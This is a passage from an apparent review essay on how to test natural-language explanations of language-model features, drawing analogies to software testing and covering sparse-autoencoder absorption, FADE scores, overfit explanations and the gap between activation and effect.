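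How counterexamples are grouped can greatly change the number of errors counted. Klees and colleagues found that 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's rule had classed as unique came from nine bugs. Similarly, an agent that reports 40 counterexamples to the explanation "names of months" may have found the same error 40 times.

The baseline needs the most care, because comparing against it shows whether adapting to the results helped. Schloegel and colleagues re-examined DARWIN, an award-winning fuzzer that learns which alterations to favour. They replaced the learned choices with random ones that changed at regular intervals, and found no statistically significant difference in how much code the two versions reached.

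## Where the comparison with software breaks down

Coverage, mutation scores and fuzzing statistics are useful for software partly because of what programs are like. Using them on explanations assumes that explanations are similar in the ways that matter. Interpretability papers seldom spell out this argument from analogy, so the version below is a reconstruction:

1. If a program fails one test, it has a defect.
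2. A correct version of the program exists.
3. The tester knows which inputs matter.
4. The tests are independent of the program.
5. The tests exercise what users rely on.
6. Explanations resemble programs in these five ways.
7. Therefore, passing a thorough suite is as good a reason to rely on an explanation as it is to rely on a program.

Plenty of software falls short on one or another of the first five points, but explanations fall short on all five. Most of the resulting problems with explanations can be fixed.

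### Exceptions and tolerances

A function that returns the number of days in February has a bug if it gives the wrong answer for 1900, even if it is right for every other year. Hardly any explanation of a model feature could meet that standard, and many that fail it are still useful. Researchers therefore have to tolerate some exceptions and decide how many before testing. Otherwise they can always choose a tolerance that the explanation meets.

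Published tolerances differ widely. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, have a language model write five sentences that should activate a feature and five that should not. The explanation passes if the first five have a higher mean activation. For the months feature, "names of months" would pass if only one of its five sentences contained a full date and the other nine sentences did not activate the feature at all. *From Input to Output* is much stricter, requiring that at least 80% of the texts written to fit the explanation activate the feature and at least 80% of the texts just outside its scope do not. But it recomputes the activation threshold for each version of the explanation, so a revised explanation could pass partly because the threshold moved. It would be safer to keep both the required percentage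 and the activation threshold fixed across revisions.

A tolerance also means little when only a few texts are tested. If the rule allows one failure in five texts, an explanation that is correct for only 60% of the texts that fit it passes about a third of the time.

An error rate doesn't show whether the exceptions have something in common. The explanation "month names in dates" misses a quarter of the texts that activate the months feature. It would pass under a 30% tolerance, even though adding "and weekdays" would remove every error. It seems sensible to first rewrite the explanation to cover any group of exceptions that a few words can describe, and to tolerate only the exceptions that remain.

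### Features that no short text describes

A programmer can repair the February function because the calendar has a rule for century years. An explanation has to match the feature's actual behavior, and there may be no short text that describes that behavior accurately.

Huang and colleagues inspected 100 explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons that were too narrow, meaning that the neuron also fired on texts the explanation didn't cover. In at least six cases, the neuron also fired on the opposite of what the explanation described. One neuron with the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" fired about as strongly on big or major ones. A better short explanation is easy to find, perhaps "the size of a change". Another neuron, supposedly for days of the week, also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", but not on days without "on" before them, which also suggests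 a better explanation. But most of the errors involved texts that were unrelated to the explanation and formed a coherent group of their own. The only accurate explanation of such a neuron is a list of unrelated topics, and a long enough list explains very little.

Sparse autoencoders should reduce this mixing, but they introduce a different problem, in which a general feature fails to activate on some examples of its concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Splitting a concept into narrower features is fairly harmless by itself. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks. Each of these still has a short, true explanation.

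Chanin and colleagues' main example is a feature of Gemma 2 2B that seems to detect tokens starting with S. It has an F1 score of 0.81 as a detector, but it doesn't fire on "short". A second feature, for the word "short" itself, fires instead. When they switched off the second feature, the model became much less likely to name the right first letter. The effect disappeared if they first removed the "starts with S" direction from that feature. The model still represented the fact that "short" starts with S, but the autoencoder had stored this information in the second feature.

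The sparsity penalty explains why the general "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short". Let $u$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $v$ the direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The internal state is $u+v$. Rebuilding it with two separate features takes an activation of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature with the direction $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ takes an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both options rebuild the state perfectly, so the single feature has the lower training loss. The general feature must then be inactive on "short", because the decoder would otherwise add $u$ twice.

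Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where 25% of inputs had a general property and 5% had a specific one. When the two occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered both. But when the specific property occurred only alongside the general one, the general feature did not activate on inputs with the specific property, so it missed a fifth of the inputs with the general property.

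*A is for Absorption* (2024) reports absorption in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025) describes how a "starts with S" feature might fire on 95% of the tokens that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures absorption for families of concepts as well as for first letters.

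Rewriting the explanation doesn't solve absorption, because "tokens that start with S, except 'short' and some others" is accurate only with the full list of exceptions. One repair is to explain a group of features instead. "Tokens that start with S" may fit the group well if a text counts as activating whenever any of its features fires. The researcher then has to find the absorbing features and show that the group doesn't also fire on other things. For a single feature, the safest conclusion is that it detects many tokens that start with S. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise warn against treating a feature's failure to fire as proof that the model lacks the information.

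### Telling a bad explanation from a bad feature

Before rewriting an explanation yet again, a researcher would like to know whether the feature is the problem. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to find out by giving each explanation four scores:

- Clarity compares texts that a language model wrote from the explanation with random natural texts. If $q$ is the probability that a written text activates the feature more strongly than a random one, clarity is $|2q-1|$.
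- Responsiveness makes the same comparison between natural texts that fit the explanation and natural texts that don't.
- Purity, described earlier, measures how well high activation picks out the texts that fit.
- Faithfulness measures how much more often the model writes about the concept when a researcher changes the feature's activation.

The published formula for clarity does not count ties as even partial wins, though ties are common because most features are inactive on most texts. If a tie counts as half a win, clarity for a rare feature is roughly the share of written texts that activate it, which makes it much like precision.

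The scores are more informative together than individually. One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation is "belt". Clarity is low because a model given that word writes about clothing. Responsiveness and purity are high because few of the natural texts mention belts in any other sense. This pattern suggests a bad explanation of a good feature. Another explanation captures its feature's main concept, but purity is low because the feature also fires on unrelated texts. Puri and colleagues conclude that this feature is mixed.

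Low purity alone isn't enough to call a feature mixed. The explanation "names of months" would lose purity on the months feature because of dates like "Tuesday the 14th", yet "names of months and weekdays in dates" describes the feature exactly. A researcher can call a feature mixed only after trying to extend the explanation and finding that the activating texts it still misses have nothing in common with the rest. Puri and colleagues would even accept an explanation that lists several unrelated topics, as long as the list is complete.

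Their averages, from 1,000 features in one layer of each model or autoencoder, suggest that both problems are common:

| Features of Gemma 2 2B | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Autoencoder, about 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder, about 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Autoencoder features are purer than neurons but harder to describe. Moving to the larger autoencoder lowers clarity by 0.11 and purity by only 0.03. Puri and colleagues suspect that the larger one divides concepts so finely that they are hard for the explaining model to name.

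*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for inspecting features by hand, describes another failure that no score for a single feature can detect. Two features may divide one concept arbitrarily, even though each looks fine by itself. The system therefore compares similar features in pairs before anyone judges an explanation. It then sorts the rest into well-explained features, features whose explanation missed a pattern in the wording or the context, and features with no coherent pattern. Only a missed pattern calls for a new explanation. For features with no coherent pattern, a test procedure needs a verdict such as "no short explanation found", which software testing does not need.

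### Strings that nobody would write

A program that reads image files should not crash on a corrupted one, so a fuzzer that finds such a crash has found a bug. If the string "14 14 June of of the" fits a feature's explanation but does not activate the feature, it is less clear whether that should count against the explanation.

Random combinations of tokens are easy to produce, and features do respond to them. In some autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, up to 29% of the features are "dead", meaning that they never fire on a large corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried 1,600 prompts on each of 1,850 dead features. Of these prompts, 150 were sentences and the rest were random combinations of tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. At least one prompt activated 576 of the features, and for 423 of those, the beginning-of-text marker and one other token were enough. But a feature that fires on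 only one such prompt in a thousand has an 80% chance of firing at least once in 1,600 attempts. The result shows that these features can fire, but it is weak evidence about what they mean.

Deliberate searches can also find input changes that alter a model's apparent concepts. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports such changes in several open models, using an algorithm adapted from one that finds harmful prompts.

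There is a good case for ignoring strings that are jumbles of tokens. Most people read an explanation like "names of months" as a summary of how a feature behaves on ordinary text. If every string counts, probably no explanation of any feature is true, and a test that every explanation fails is useless. A judge may also be unable to say sensibly whether a jumble of tokens fits an explanation.

The case for counting unnatural inputs is strongest when someone relies on the feature as a detector. Suppose a hospital uses the months feature to find dates in letters before releasing the letters. Scanning errors can produce "l4 Jun3 l998", which nobody would write on purpose, and if the feature misses it, the hospital reveals a patient's date of birth. When a detector is meant to catch misuse, an opponent has a reason to search for strings that it misses.

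Whether an unnatural counterexample refutes an explanation depends on which inputs the explanation claims to cover. The researcher should state those inputs with the explanation and count ordinary and unnatural counterexamples separately. If the claim is about ordinary text, she can also try to turn an unnatural counterexample into a normal sentence. For example, if a feature said to activate on dates fails to do so on a strange string containing a date, she can test "We met on 14 June". If the feature doesn't activate there either, the explanation is wrong about ordinary text too.

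Artificial strings can still suggest explanations with little computation. *From Input to Output* finds a feature's triggers by inserting each token of the vocabulary into a very short template. After revision, explanations from these probes averaged an input score of 88.5%, compared with 91.4% for those that started from corpus examples. (The input score combines the two shares that must each reach 80%.) The probes also revealed activating tokens that were missing from the corpus examples.

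### Explanations revised until they pass

Programmers also change code until it passes its tests, but patching an explanation takes only a few words. The explanation "Names of months, except in 'June Carter' and 'June is the wettest month'" classifies both texts correctly but fails on "April is the driest month". The original tests can no longer reveal the error, because the explanation contains their answers.

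Fitting an explanation to a score can do similar harm. Puri and colleagues examined explanations of Llama 3.1 8B neurons written by a model that other researchers had trained on explanations with high simulation scores. The top tenth by simulation score had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the average, and lower purity. Puri and colleagues' own explanations had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity, though the comparison somewhat favors them because the team had used FADE to improve its prompts.

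Agents that revise their explanations repeatedly are more likely to produce one that passes by luck. The agent in *From Input to Output* revises its explanations for up to ten rounds, guided by the scores that decide whether they pass, and keeps the best version. If each version had a 10% chance of passing a fresh set of tests by luck, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten versions passed, even with no real improvement.

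In the paper, the agent records lessons from features it has already explained, and these lessons raised its success rate on held-out features from 58% to 92%. This is good evidence that the lessons carry over to other features. It doesn't show that a finished explanation would pass new tests, because the agent still revises each new explanation against its own scores. A second model's verdicts matched 87.1% of the pass decisions on the feature's output, but it was given the same evidence, so this checks the judge and not the choice of tests.

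Testers should set aside some texts until the explanation is final and use them only once. If the explanation fails and they revise it, they need new texts to test the revision. Drawing the reserved texts at random from the same pool guards against an explanation that fits the other texts by chance, but not against cases missing from the whole pool. If one language model wrote all the texts from the same prompt, the reserved ones probably omit the same cases as the others. At least some of the reserved texts should come from another source, such as a different model or a corpus.

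Kim, Lee and colleagues raise the related concern that when language models both write and grade explanations, an error common to both steps may go unnoticed. Their system has a person look for a pattern in the activating texts before reading any explanation, and it also compares explanations from three models. Agreement among the three is some evidence for an explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that models can share a bias.

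### What activates a feature and what it does

Someone who tests a calculator on sums and then uses it for sums has tested the behavior they rely on. An explanation of a feature describes only which inputs activate it. People who edit a model, or amplify a feature to change what the model writes (called steering), also need an effect claim, meaning a claim about how the model's output changes with the feature. An effect claim can't be tested by checking which texts activate the feature, however many texts are used.

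Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of claim in 2023. Their observational test gave the top-scoring GPT-2 XL explanations a mean precision of 0.64, a mean recall of 0.50 and a mean F1 score of 0.56. They checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% valid. Explanations about the form of words, such as spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. Pairing explanations with random neurons gave an F1 score of 0.

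They also asked whether a group of neurons with similar explanations would do better. For each group, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the neurons' activations whether a text fits the explanation.

| F1 score with a trained classifier | 1 neuron | 2 neurons | 4 neurons | 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with the most similar explanations | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Random neurons | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

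Larger groups scored higher, but the advantage of choosing neurons by their explanations shrank from 0.31 to 0.04. With 16 neurons, the classifier did nearly as well without the explanations.

The intervention test works by copying activations between two runs of the model. To illustrate it, Huang and colleagues use the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which the model should complete with 2024. A researcher runs the model on "The year after 2000 is", records a neuron's activation, and inserts that value while the model processes the first prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. In general, for a neuron $a$, a base prompt $b$ and a source prompt $s$, the intervention succeeds if

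$$M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b) = M(s),$$

where $M(s)$ is the model's normal answer to $s$, and the left side is its answer to $b$ with the copied activation. The score is the share of prompt pairs on which this holds.

The tasks included converting units, choosing a verb's tense and naming capital cities, with 256 pairs of prompts each. Huang and colleagues intervened on groups ranging from 1% to 100% of the neurons in one or more layers. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random, though explanations about numbers did better than chance. Choosing neurons that fired selectively on the relevant tokens worked far better throughout. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that fired most selectively accounted for 80% of the effect.

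That comparison shows that some groups of neurons did influence the answers and that the explanations failed to identify them, so the poor result was not entirely due to the neurons. But Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour, so a single neuron may be too small a unit for most claims about effects. The explanations also described the inputs poorly, so the experiment can't show whether a good explanation would have predicted the effects.

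Later work separates the two questions better. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model write words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. It would count as unexplained in tests on activating texts, although its effect is easy to state.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared explanations based on the texts that activate a feature with two methods that describe the feature's effects. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns internal states into token scores, to see which tokens the feature promotes. The other amplifies the feature and records which tokens become more likely. To test a description, they amplified the feature on open-ended prompts such as "I think", did the same with two random features, and asked a judge which of the three sets of output matched the description. Descriptions based on inputs usually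 scored higher on the input test and descriptions based on effects scored higher on this output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the methods generally did best on both.

A judge choosing among three sets of outputs can succeed with a very loose description, because random features tend to produce obviously different text. Using outputs from similar features would make the test harder, just as near misses do when the test uses activating texts.

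The inputs that activate a feature can also differ from its effect on the output when both are described well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined 100 features whose input and effect descriptions had both passed their tests, and found that the two descriptions were similar for only 41 features. One feature outside those 41 fires on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

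*From Input to Output* finds a similar split in 215 features whose input and output descriptions both passed testing. The two descriptions had the same meaning for 29.3% of the features and different but related meanings for 63.7%, such as a feature that fires on "tourism" and promotes destinations like Malibu and Kauai. The remaining 7.0% had no clear connection, such as a feature that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst". The exact shares depend on how strictly the classifier judges whether two meanings are the same, since a lenient reader might give the tourism feature a single label, "travel".

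The paper also tests a third claim, which links input to effect, by having a judge rate whether the link makes sense. Two researchers mostly agreed with the judge, but people and language models can find a plausible link between many pairs of topics, so this agreement is limited evidence that the link is real. A useful control would be to pair one feature's inputs with another's effects and measure how often the judge still approves.

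Activations can be a poor guide to effects even with unlimited data. Guo and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical models that give the same answers for every internal state that natural prompts produce, but different answers when an edit moves the state in a direction that natural prompts never do. No record of activations and answers on natural prompts can distinguish the two. In their experiments, when switching off one feature had any effect, predictions from the model's gradients got the direction of the effect right in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from a linear fit to activations were right in only 17% to 35%. Part of the reason may be that the fit uses only the last token of the prompt, and so predicts no change for a feature that fires earlier.

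Effect tests have their own limits. Removing a feature by rebuilding the whole internal state also removes everything that the autoencoder failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids this by changing only the feature's contribution:

$$h' = h + D(z' - z).$$

Even a clean edit may change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a published example in which an edit changed the answer by activating a component that is normally inactive. Conversely, switching off a feature the model does use may change nothing if another feature can take its place. A successful edit is therefore evidence that changing the feature changes the output, but not yet that the model normally works that way.

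Researchers can still adapt the earlier criteria to effect claims, using prompts and edits as the tests. Suppose someone claims that amplifying the months feature makes the model write a year. A researcher could amplify it after "We met on 14 June" and check whether a year becomes more likely than when a random feature is amplified by the same amount. A mutant claim, that the feature promotes numbers of any kind, would survive this test. To try to reject it, the researcher could amplify the feature after "The recipe needs" and check whether quantities also become more likely.
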